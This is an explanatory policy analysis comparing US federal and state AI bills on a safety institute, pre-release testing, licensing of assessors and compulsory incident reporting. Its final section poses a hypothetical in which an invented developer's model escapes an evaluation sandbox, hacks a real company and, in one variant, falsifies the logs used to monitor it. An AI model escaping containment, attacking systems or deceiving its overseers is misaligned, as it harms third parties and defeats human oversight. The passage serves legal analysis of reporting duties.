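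Nine of the fifteen section headings in S. 3952 also appear word for word elsewhere in the draft, including those on testbeds, international coalitions and research security. The House drafters may have worked from S. 3952, from the 2024 committee version, which shares several of these headings, or from an unpublished text that both chambers had. S. 3952 had been public for three months, so copying from it is the simplest explanation. In that case, the draft drew directly on a stalled bill and, through it, on the failed 2024 bill.

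The committee bill's text is dated 16 June, twelve days after the discussion draft came out. It drops the borrowed list and nearly all of the Senate wording, keeping mainly a definition of an AI model. It also keeps several of the duties that the House drafters had not taken from the Senate, such as protecting models against seven kinds of attack, which it lists in the same order as the draft.

The new bill also retains wording from H.R. 9497. Its main section still has the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", although the center no longer has that name. The 2024 bill's official description referred to American leadership in the research, development and evaluation of "the robustness, resilience, and safety of artificial intelligence systems". The new bill's description is the same except that it omits "the robustness, resilience, and safety of". The last clause,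 which updates a table of contents, still uses the center's name from the discussion draft, so the bill has two names for the center.

Obernolte's discussion draft therefore took wording from both chambers, but the bill that has cleared a committee is based mainly on his own failed bill. Comparing only the 2024 Senate bill with the latest House text would probably not reveal that the House package once included the Senate's language.

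### Splitting the package

The 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as a single bill. Its sponsors instead split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules for the largest models went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

It isn't clear how many of the pieces have cleared committee. Saxena writes that all 11 passed the House Science Committee in July, but also that the sponsors sent each one to the committee responsible for its subject. Roll Call describes ten bills approved on 25 June. Some of those, such as one on measuring data centers' energy and water use, don't match any heading in the draft.

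As of 17 September 2026, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said that the bills could be combined into one for a vote in December. The day before, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. A December House vote would leave the Senate only a few weeks to act before the Congress ends. If the bills expire then, legislation for Obernolte's center will have failed in two consecutive Congresses, despite a unanimous committee vote the second time.

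### What a statute would add

The institute has operated without any of these bills becoming law, including through a change of president. Roll Call reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026, the same amount that H.R. 9497 would have authorized for fiscal year 2025. An authorizing law can therefore seem unnecessary.

A law would not guarantee the center a larger budget, because Congress must also appropriate any money the law authorizes. The $20 million a year in the committee bill would be only a target for the appropriators. Obernolte considers that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported an increase. The center could have spent the fees in the discussion draft without a further vote in Congress, but the committee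 bill leaves them out.

Supporters of S. 3952 emphasize the center's lack of resources. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the center's staff and funding. His comparison supports a larger appropriation, which Congress could pass without authorizing the center. S. 3952 does not specify an amount of funding for it.

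The case for a statute is stronger on hiring. NIST's authority to recruit technical experts outside the normal process was due to expire in 2027, according to the Congressional Budget Office's summary in LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The 2024 House bill would have extended it to 2029, and the 2024 Senate bill to 2035. The committee bill would give the center its own authority to hire up to 15 people, with pay as high as the vice president's. Losing such an authority could considerably hurt an office that competes with AI companies for staff. Obernolte also proposed removing the 15-person limit but withdrew that amendment too.

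A law could also protect what companies tell the center. S. 3952 and both House texts of 2026 exempt confidential material from public disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. That act already protects trade secrets, so the benefit is partly greater certainty. The House texts also ban using the information to regulate the company that supplied it. The Commerce Department could not impose that ban on other agencies or the states by itself. Companies may share more on those terms, but the ban could prevent a regulator from acting on a danger that the center had learned about.

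Authorization would most clearly protect the institute from abolition. All five texts say that the government "shall establish" the body, so a commerce secretary who closed it would be breaking the law, although H.R. 9497 made this duty subject to the availability of funds. S. 4178 would also have fixed the institute's name by law. But no authorization could stop a secretary who disliked the institute from neglecting it. H.R. 9497, for example, says only that the center's activities "may include" evaluations and research.

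The protection would also be temporary in the House versions, where the center would expire after three years under the discussion draft and five under the committee bill. S. 3952 sets no end date. The committee bill would also allow the secretary to study moving the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency, with recommendations to Congress on its powers and funding.

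## Comparing federal texts on licensing and testing before release

The testing bills are harder to connect than the institute bills because each had different sponsors: Romney's group, then Hawley and Blumenthal, then two pairs of House members in 2026. Any link between them must appear in the texts, as shared wording or rules that work the same way.

### How S. 5616 would have worked

S. 5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days of enactment. An Under Secretary with national security experience, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would have run it. Eight named agencies would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more, and the office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules.

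The text in AGORA covers a model above the compute threshold only if it is accessible to users in the United States and is either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations. Read literally, the access condition would exclude the unreleased models the bill is about until their release, when the time for testing had passed. A court would probably have read it as covering models meant for American users.

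The bill would have given the Under Secretary a year to design a standard evaluation of how much a model added to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, compared with what a person could do without access to a covered model. The Under Secretary would also have written rubrics for judging whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, but the bill would have barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk.

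The developer would run the evaluation itself. Suppose a company called Marlow has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell it in the United States.

1. During training, Marlow follows the office's standards for red-teaming and a separate set of federal cybersecurity standards, and reports that it has done so.
2. Marlow runs the evaluation. In one test, 10 of 100 volunteers can plan the production of a toxin without the model, and 25 of 100 can with it.
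3. Marlow sends the results to the office with a written notice, which the office accepts on 1 March.
4. The Under Secretary may open a review, but doesn't have to. If she does, she must finish it by 29 May, the 90th day, and can demand more material from Marlow in the meantime.
5. She decides that Marlow's safeguards are too weak and prohibits the release. She must notify Marlow within five days, by 3 June, and explain why.
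6. Marlow adds filters and requests a second review on 1 July. This one is compulsory, and she must finish it by 28 September. Marlow could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide.

Anyone who knowingly released the model despite the prohibition could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking any other rule in the bill could cost up to $1 million a day.

The bill had a gap between steps 3 and 5. It forbade the release of a model that the Under Secretary had already prohibited, but it did not expressly require a developer to wait for her decision. Marlow could have argued that it was free to release the model on 2 March because it had run the evaluation and given notice. A later prohibition could still have ended access to a model that customers used over the internet, but if Marlow had published the weights, nobody could have recalled them. The Secretary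 could have closed the gap by setting timelines by regulation, which the bill allowed but did not require.

Several provisions applied to other companies. Owners of very large data centers would have had to report where the centers were. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing providers would have had to collect information about foreign customers, including who ultimately owned them, and report suspicious transactions.

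### How S. 2938 would work

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill moves the testing to the Energy Department and has the government conduct it. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would set up a program to test models under classified conditions, using red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors" and, where feasible, outside assessors. The bill covers any AI system above the compute threshold, whatever its purpose.

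Under the text in AGORA, developers must take part and hand over whatever the department requests, which may include the code, training data and model weights. Nobody may deploy a system without complying. The fine is at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

Suppose Marlow refuses to supply its weights and sells the model anyway for 30 days. It would owe at least $30 million under S. 2938, whereas $30 million would have been the most it could owe for a 30-day violation under S. 5616. But if Marlow cooperates and its model does badly in testing, S. 2938 gives the department no power to stop the release. Marlow would receive a formal report on the risks and could start selling the next day.

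S. 2938 also covers models that are never released outside the company. The duty to participate applies to developers, and a company becomes a developer when it starts training a covered system. Under S. 5616, only a developer seeking to deploy would have had to run the evaluation.

The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define what counts as participating. If the department took a year to test Marlow's model, Marlow could say that it had done everything required of it, while the department might reply that participation was still under way. The obligations also have no start date of their own, so they would seem to apply on enactment, up to 90 days before the program had to exist.

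Licensing returns in the program's plan for permanent oversight, which the Energy Secretary must send Congress within 360 days and update every year until the program ends after seven years. The plan "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. Read strictly, this means the Secretary could not conclude that licensing is unnecessary. The same two senators proposed licensing developers outright in 2023, so this is the clearest case of a licensing idea carrying over from one proposal to another, though in a much weaker form. The program must also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization.

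Blackburn became a cosponsor of S. 2938 in March 2026, the same month she released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It is uncertain whether that draft includes the Energy Department program. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* names two other bipartisan bills that she incorporated, one on children's online safety and one on the unauthorized use of people's voices and likenesses. It also mentions audits of high-risk systems for political discrimination, but no testing by the Energy Department. The article describes the whole draft in one paragraph, so the omission is weak evidence that the draft leaves the program out.

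### The shared definitions

S. 5616 and S. 2938 share wording only in two definitions. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, defines the same terms in different words.

| Part of the definition | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy: the act | "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" | The same | "make a frontier model available" |
| Deploy: to whom | "outside the custody of the developer" | The same | "to a third party" |
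| Deploy: open models | "including by releasing an open source" model | "including by releasing an open-source" system | Not mentioned |
| Developer: main verbs | "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" | "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" | "has trained, or initiated the training of" |
| Developer: when it begins | "including by taking steps to initiate a training run" | The same | Covered by the main verbs |

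The clause about a training run makes coincidence even less likely than the definition of "deploy" alone would. Both bills use this roundabout way of saying that a company has begun training, and both put it at the end of a definition whose other verbs differ between the two bills.

If Hawley's staff had used S. 5616 as their template, they would probably have copied some of its mechanisms, such as the baseline or the 90-day review, along with the definitions. Hawley's text contains none of those mechanisms. That slightly favors the other explanation, that the Senate's drafting attorneys reused the definitions, although a staff member who disliked Romney's approach might also have wanted only his definitions. In either case, the failed bill would have contributed only two pieces of wording.

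S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act also share the phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than"; the wording in S. 5616 is slightly different. But both the phrase and the threshold it introduces were already in Executive Order 14110.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the discussion draft it was based on. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill relies on published safety plans, private assessors and an emergency power, with no routine government review before release.

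The duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years. The text of 22 July, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model before or at release; report serious incidents |
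| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

The annual auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own plan. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the developer's practices are good enough. The standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

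The IVO holds the license. To get one, an organization submits a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, setting out its tests and methods and how it will keep them current. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the IVO loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to be too dangerous. In the last case, the IVO can keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and that the developer failed to fix it, which gives it a strong reason to document the problems it finds. The bill also protects IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

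An IVO must report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will address any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough. A negative opinion does not by itself stop a release, although the Under Secretary could write rules requiring some corrections.

Developers have a year to hire an IVO once the department has licensed one with room for new clients. The department has up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the first assessment could come more than eighteen months after enactment. If no applicant qualified, developers would never have to hire one. The bill orders annual reports from the Government Accountability Office on the supply of IVOs, which suggests that the sponsors saw this risk.

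An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use and release. Suppose Marlow is now a very large developer and released its model on 1 March with the required report. After an IVO's referral, the Secretary serves Marlow with a provisional order on 1 May.

1. Marlow has until 11 May to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
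2. If Marlow applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 June.
3. The provisional order lapses on 15 June, after 45 days. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding of imminent risk.
4. A final order issued on 15 June would lapse on 13 September, after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding and renewed it.

If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has only five days to issue the final order. Marlow can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully defies an order faces up to ten years in prison. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the procedure as the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so the bill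 would limit the President's options as well as create a new power.

### The American AI Security Act

In September 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced a bill that would bring back government review before release. He introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

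If the NSA recommended changes, the developer would generally have to make them before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If Marlow gave access on 1 March, it would have an answer or be free to release by about the end of April. This rule is clearer than the one in S. 5616, which did not say what would happen if the Under Secretary never finished.

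Gottheimer's bill is the closest of the later bills to Romney's S. 5616 in its mechanism. Under both, government officials conduct a national security review of models before release, covering a short list of weapons and cyber risks, and can hold a model back. But the reasons Gottheimer has given in public are more recent. In June, he objected to the administration's new system of voluntary review. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Gottheimer, 2026), he cited Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model as a case where a company had cooperated voluntarily, and argued that others might not. When he announced the bill, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quoted him on "warning signs flashing red". Neither source mentions Romney's bill.

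The length of the review also suggests that Gottheimer may have started from the executive order and made it compulsory, rather than from Romney's bill. The voluntary system gives the government up to 30 days with a model, which is closer to Gottheimer's first deadline than Romney's 90 days is.

### What became of each provision

The table below lists all the main operative provisions of S. 5616, including those that disappeared, because looking only for matches makes any two bills on the same subject seem related. "Kept" means a later bill has substantially the same rule, whatever the wording; "changed" means it does a similar job in another way; and "gone" means it has nothing comparable. The last column is based on descriptions of Gottheimer's bill by MeriTalk and New Jersey 101.5, and a dash means neither mentions the provision.

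| S. 5616 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Kept | Kept | — |
| Advice to Congress on the definition every two years | Changed: Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves | Changed: Under Secretary may raise thresholds | — |
| Commerce review office under a Senate-confirmed official | Changed: Energy Department program | Changed: official appointed by the Secretary | Changed: Commerce writes rules, NSA reviews |
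| Staff from other agencies and 50 special hires | Gone | Gone | — |
| Government designs a standard evaluation | Changed: government also runs it | Changed: IVOs propose methods, department approves them | Changed: NSA evaluates |
| Developer runs it and submits the results | Changed: developer supplies materials | Changed: developer publishes its own assessments | Changed: developer gives NSA access |
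| Comparison with a baseline | Gone | Changed: publicly available information excluded | — |
| Tests limited to weapons and cyber risks | Gone | Gone | Kept |
| Rubrics for judging safeguards | Gone | Changed: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | — |
| Government review before release, within 90 days | Changed: compulsory testing, no deadline | Gone | Kept, within 30 or 60 days |
| Power to prohibit a release | Changed: no release without participation | Changed: emergency orders | Changed: NSA recommendations generally binding |
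| Explanation, second review and appeal | Gone | Changed: hearing and court review | — |
| Compulsory red-teaming standards | Changed: department's red teams | Changed: minimum requirements for safety plans | — |
| Cybersecurity standards for model weights | Gone | Changed: part of the developer's plan | — |
| Customer checks by chip sellers and cloud providers | Gone | Gone | — |
| Reporting of large data centers | Gone | Gone | — |
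| Developers report on their compliance | Changed: materials on request | Changed: annual audit | Changed: information on training and tests |
| Procedures to protect company secrets | Gone | Kept | — |
| Optional help from the AI Safety Institute | Changed: program recommends safeguards | Gone | — |
| Reports to Congress on the office and new risks | Changed: annual oversight plan | Changed: reports on incidents, IVOs and orders | — |
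| Fines of up to $1 million a day | Changed: at least $1 million | Kept, with more for defying an order | — |
| Up to ten years in prison for defying a prohibition | Gone | Kept, for emergency orders | — |
| Court enforcement by the Attorney General | Gone | Kept, with state attorneys general added | — |
| $50 million authorized | Gone | Gone | — |

S. 2938 shares wording with S. 5616, but the FRONTIER Act, which does not, resembles it more in substance. Of the 24 provisions, S. 2938 keeps one, changes 11 and drops 12, while the FRONTIER Act keeps five, changes 12 and drops seven. Some of these classifications are debatable, but changing two or three would not alter the result.

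This is partly because the FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long, several times the length of S. 2938, and so has more room for similar provisions. Most of the provisions it keeps are also ordinary. Daily fines, enforcement by the Attorney General and protection for trade secrets appear in many regulatory laws, and a drafter would include them without having seen S. 5616. The ten-year maximum sentence for defying an order is a more specific match, but ten years is a common maximum in federal law.

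The more distinctive provisions were reused less. Neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act has the customer checks or the data center reports, although S. 2938 requires the Energy Secretary to propose ways of monitoring hardware and cloud use. The FRONTIER Act replaces the standard evaluation with methods that each IVO devises for itself. Press accounts of Gottheimer's bill cover only seven of the 24 provisions, including the main steps of Romney's review. The bill keeps two of the seven and changes five. Journalists are likely to report a bill's central mechanism first, so this result probably overstates the resemblance.

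### From licensed developers to licensed assessors

The 2023 framework would have licensed the companies that develop advanced models. The FRONTIER Act licenses the organizations that assess them.

The FRONTIER Act keeps three of the 2023 license's four conditions, dropping only data governance. It imposes them directly on developers, though it lets developers choose most of the tests. It also keeps a form of registration, which a large developer must have to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. A supporter of the 2023 framework could reasonably see this as a form of licensing that Congress might accept, in which the government approves the examiners instead of the companies and keeps the power to shut a model down.

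Registration under the FRONTIER Act requires a filing but not approval. The developer gives its name, addresses, owners and contacts and pays a fee, and the bill provides no grounds for refusing a registration. The penalty for operating without registering is $10,000 a day, which is very small for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

The larger difference is the effect of government inaction. Under a license, Marlow cannot release its model until an official approves it, so delay keeps the model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, Marlow can release its model on the day it publishes its report, and the model stays in use unless the government finds an imminent danger and justifies an order. The two systems give opposite results when the danger is hard to demonstrate, so it seems wrong to call them the same idea, even though they share a purpose and several duties.

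The House scheme also has closer sources than a two-page framework from 2023. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites DLA Piper analysts who thought the June draft's rules for developers appeared to draw on laws in California, New York and Illinois. One possible source for the IVOs themselves is California's SB 813, a bill under which private bodies would certify AI developers with the state's approval. Another is financial auditing. The FRONTIER Act uses the language of accounting firms when it has IVOs look for any "material weakness" and has a "lead assessment partner" sign their reports.

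The rules for IVOs also changed after the June draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft that required licensed auditors for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gave supervision to CAISI, and set an expiry date three years after enactment. The July bill applied the IVO requirement only to the very largest companies, gave supervision to the new Under Secretary, and had no expiry date. A provision can change this much in seven weeks under the same lead sponsors, so differences between bills written years apart by different people are weak evidence of whether one influenced the other.

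Politics may explain the move to private assessors better than any earlier text. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that the large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing. Gottheimer objects to relying on it. He said in November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His objection is strongest for weapons risks, where the information needed to judge a model's answers may be secret. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to show technical qualifications but does not require a clearance.

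### The bills at the end of 2026

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. By the end of that month, it was no longer clear that he and Trahan, the bill's other author, were working on the same text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

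Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan will have more influence over the next version than she had over the first. The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act will expire with the current Congress unless they become law first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for safety rules for frontier models. The law firm sees support in both parties for making those rules mandatory but is unsure what can become law while a Republican president can veto it.

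## Comparing texts on reporting AI incidents

Proposals for reporting AI incidents come from two traditions. In cybersecurity, researchers and companies voluntarily report software flaws to shared public databases, and the failed incident bills of 2024 would have extended that practice to AI. Since September 2025, three states have instead required frontier developers to report dangerous events to the government by a deadline, and the FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal duty. The voluntary proposals of 2026 clearly descend from the 2024 bills, but the compulsory rules mostly have other sources.

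### Voluntary tracking

The National Vulnerability Database is NIST's public catalog of known weaknesses in software and hardware. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), the Warner-Tillis bill numbered S. 4230, would have given NIST 180 days to start adapting the catalog to AI and a year to build a separate public database of AI incidents. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could have reported confirmed or suspected incidents. NIST would have decided which were serious enough to include and kept the affected people and companies anonymous unless they agreed to be named.

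The bill defined safety incidents and security incidents, and neither definition required actual harm. A safety incident was an event that increased the risk of an AI system causing physical or psychological harm or endangering life, health, property or the environment. An example would be a chatbot starting to recommend dangerous drug doses. A security incident was an event that made it easier for an outsider to extract information about a system or manipulate it, which would include somebody finding a way to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions.

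Deborah Ross introduced two bills on the subject on 20 September 2024. One was the House version of the Warner-Tillis bill, which she and Don Beyer announced in *Ross, Beyer Introduce Legislation to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Security, Mitigate Risk Incidents* (Office of Rep. Deborah Ross). That bill was referred to committees and went no further, according to Congress Docket's *Secure A.I. Act of 2024* (2024).

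Ross's other bill, H.R. 9720, reused part of the Senate text in a weaker form. Both bills directed NIST to "initiate a process to update" the National Vulnerability Database's procedures so that the database would cover AI weaknesses "to the greatest extent practicable". The committee's copy of H.R. 9720 has "secure_ai" in its file name. Ross called the Warner-Tillis bill companion legislation, according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024).

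H.R. 9720 left out the incident database. It would only have had NIST convene interested groups to consider a process for voluntary reporting, then tell Congress the results within three years. NIST had little capacity to do more. That February, it had temporarily stopped adding explanatory information to entries in the existing database, and its program manager blamed budget cuts, flat staffing and a high volume of email, according to CyberScoop.

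On 18 June 2026, Ross introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with Beyer and Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican. Two days later she had a revised text ready, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which combines a new program on AI "flaws" with the incident study from her 2024 bill.

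| Clause | H.R. 9720, September 2024 | H.R. 9333, revised text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Ross, Obernolte, Beyer | Ross, Hurd, Beyer |
| Agency | NIST, with advice from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | The same |
| Weaknesses covered | "Security vulnerability": a weakness that somebody could exploit or an accident could trigger | "Flaw": conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, with or without malice or harm |
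| Database | Adapt the National Vulnerability Database | Build a national database of flaws or modify an existing one |
| Incidents | Consider a process for tracking "substantial" incidents | Consider the same process, without the word "substantial" |
| Tasks in the incident study | Definitions, cost-effectiveness, guidelines, documentation, norms for disclosure | The same five in the same order, almost word for word |
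| Duty to report | None | None |
| Enforcement | Expressly gives NIST no new authority | No such clause, but no enforcement powers either |
| Money | Depends on appropriations | No such condition |
| Report to Congress | Within three years | The same |

The matching incident study, lead sponsor and agency leave no real doubt about reuse. Ross's 2024 bill was also still before Congress in Lieu and Obernolte's April package of more than 20 bills, according to the Office of Congresswoman Ross.

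The 2026 text drops the word "substantial", possibly in response to criticism. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, supported H.R. 9720 in committee but complained that it did not define a substantial incident. Under the 2026 text, NIST should also consider criteria for which incidents to include. These changes would not have satisfied Posey, who wanted elected members, not an agency, to decide which incidents count.

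The new definition of a flaw goes well beyond traditional cybersecurity. If a model deleted files after a user told it not to, that would count as a flaw even if nobody had attacked the model and the files were worthless. However, the program would remain voluntary. Rep. Deborah Ross's office described it in *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. Both Ross bills omit the Warner-Tillis definitions of incidents and leave NIST and the groups it consults to write their own.

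### Compulsory reporting

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework was the only federal proposal of 2023 and 2024 that would have required developers to report incidents, as a condition of their license. It did not define an incident or set a deadline. The senators' later bill, S. 2938, defines an "adverse AI incident" only for its testing program and does not require reports.

That is probably for the best, because the definition is extremely broad. In the bill's official text, loss of control includes an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Read literally, that covers a customer service chatbot that helped somebody write a poem. A duty to report every such event would overwhelm the department with reports.

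California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, the same day that Hawley introduced S. 2938. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion.
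3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The injury conditions were added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists them among the changes made to address opposition, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

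In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that gave developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it kept the 72-hour deadline but brought its definitions closer to those in California's law. The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a deception clause that also closely follows California's.

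Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states. New York and Illinois also set the same penalties, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* and Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a federal text from 2026 that would make reporting compulsory. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican (not Senator Jerry Moran, who cosponsored Romney's S. 5616), drafted it in June. Its title resembles that of Ross's 2024 bill, but their contents have little in common. Moran's bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, dangerous events, and near misses, in which only luck or someone else's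 conduct prevented serious harm.

| Text | Who reports | What counts | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Nobody | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization risk, threats to infrastructure, serious erosion of liberties and markets; attempts at any of these | — | — | — |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | The four incidents listed above | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million |
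| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers | Close to California's list | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers | Close to California's list | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | California's list without the injury conditions | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million a day |
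| Moran's bill | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Evasion of oversight, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, near misses | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days from knowledge or a reasonable belief | $2 million a day |

All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to the police, though the state laws also allow it to go to another suitable public safety body. Moran's bill leaves it to the Commerce Department to set the deadline for urgent reports.

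Summaries of the Illinois law differ on when reporting begins. Carahsoft gives 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reports among the duties that start a year later.

### One incident under each text

Suppose Marlow, the invented developer from the testing examples, is evaluating an unreleased frontier model's hacking skills on a simulated network. The model finds a gap in the network's isolation, reaches the internet and breaks into the servers of a real company, Brightwater. Nobody is hurt, the repairs cost $200,000, and the model's weights never leave Marlow. Marlow's staff discover the break-in at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027. In a second version, the model also falsifies the logs that Marlow uses to monitor it.

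The table assumes that every text is law and fully in operation, and that the New York and Illinois definitions include California's injury conditions.

| Text | The model hides nothing | The model falsifies the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act, 2024 | Voluntary report to NIST | The same |
| H.R. 9720, 2024 | No reporting channel yet | The same |
| H.R. 9333, 2026 | Voluntary report of the flaw | The same |
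| S. 2938 | No report, but information on request | The same |
| California | No report | By 16 March |
| New York and Illinois | No report | By 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| FRONTIER Act | By 9 a.m. on 4 March | The same |
| Moran's bill | By 8 March | The same |

California would not require a report in the first version, even though a model escaped and attacked another company, because the weights are safe, nobody is injured, and $200,000 is far below the billion dollars in the definition of catastrophic risk. It would require one in the version where the model falsifies the logs, because that deceives the developer. The exception for tests probably would not apply, since Marlow designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception. Marlow could still dispute whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

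The injury condition also weakens California's 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. Loss of control doesn't count as one until someone is hurt. If Brightwater ran hospital equipment and the model had disabled it, patients might be in danger but not yet injured. Unless the model had also deceived Marlow, the law would probably not require the urgent report in time to prevent injuries.

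Under the U.S. Congress text of the FRONTIER Act, loss of control alone is enough to require a report, so Marlow would have to report the hospital case within 24 hours and the original case within 72. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so Marlow could argue that it never lost control because it could shut the model down at any time.

Moran's bill expressly covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems. It exempts behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but only if the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in normal use. After the attack on Brightwater, Marlow would have trouble proving that.

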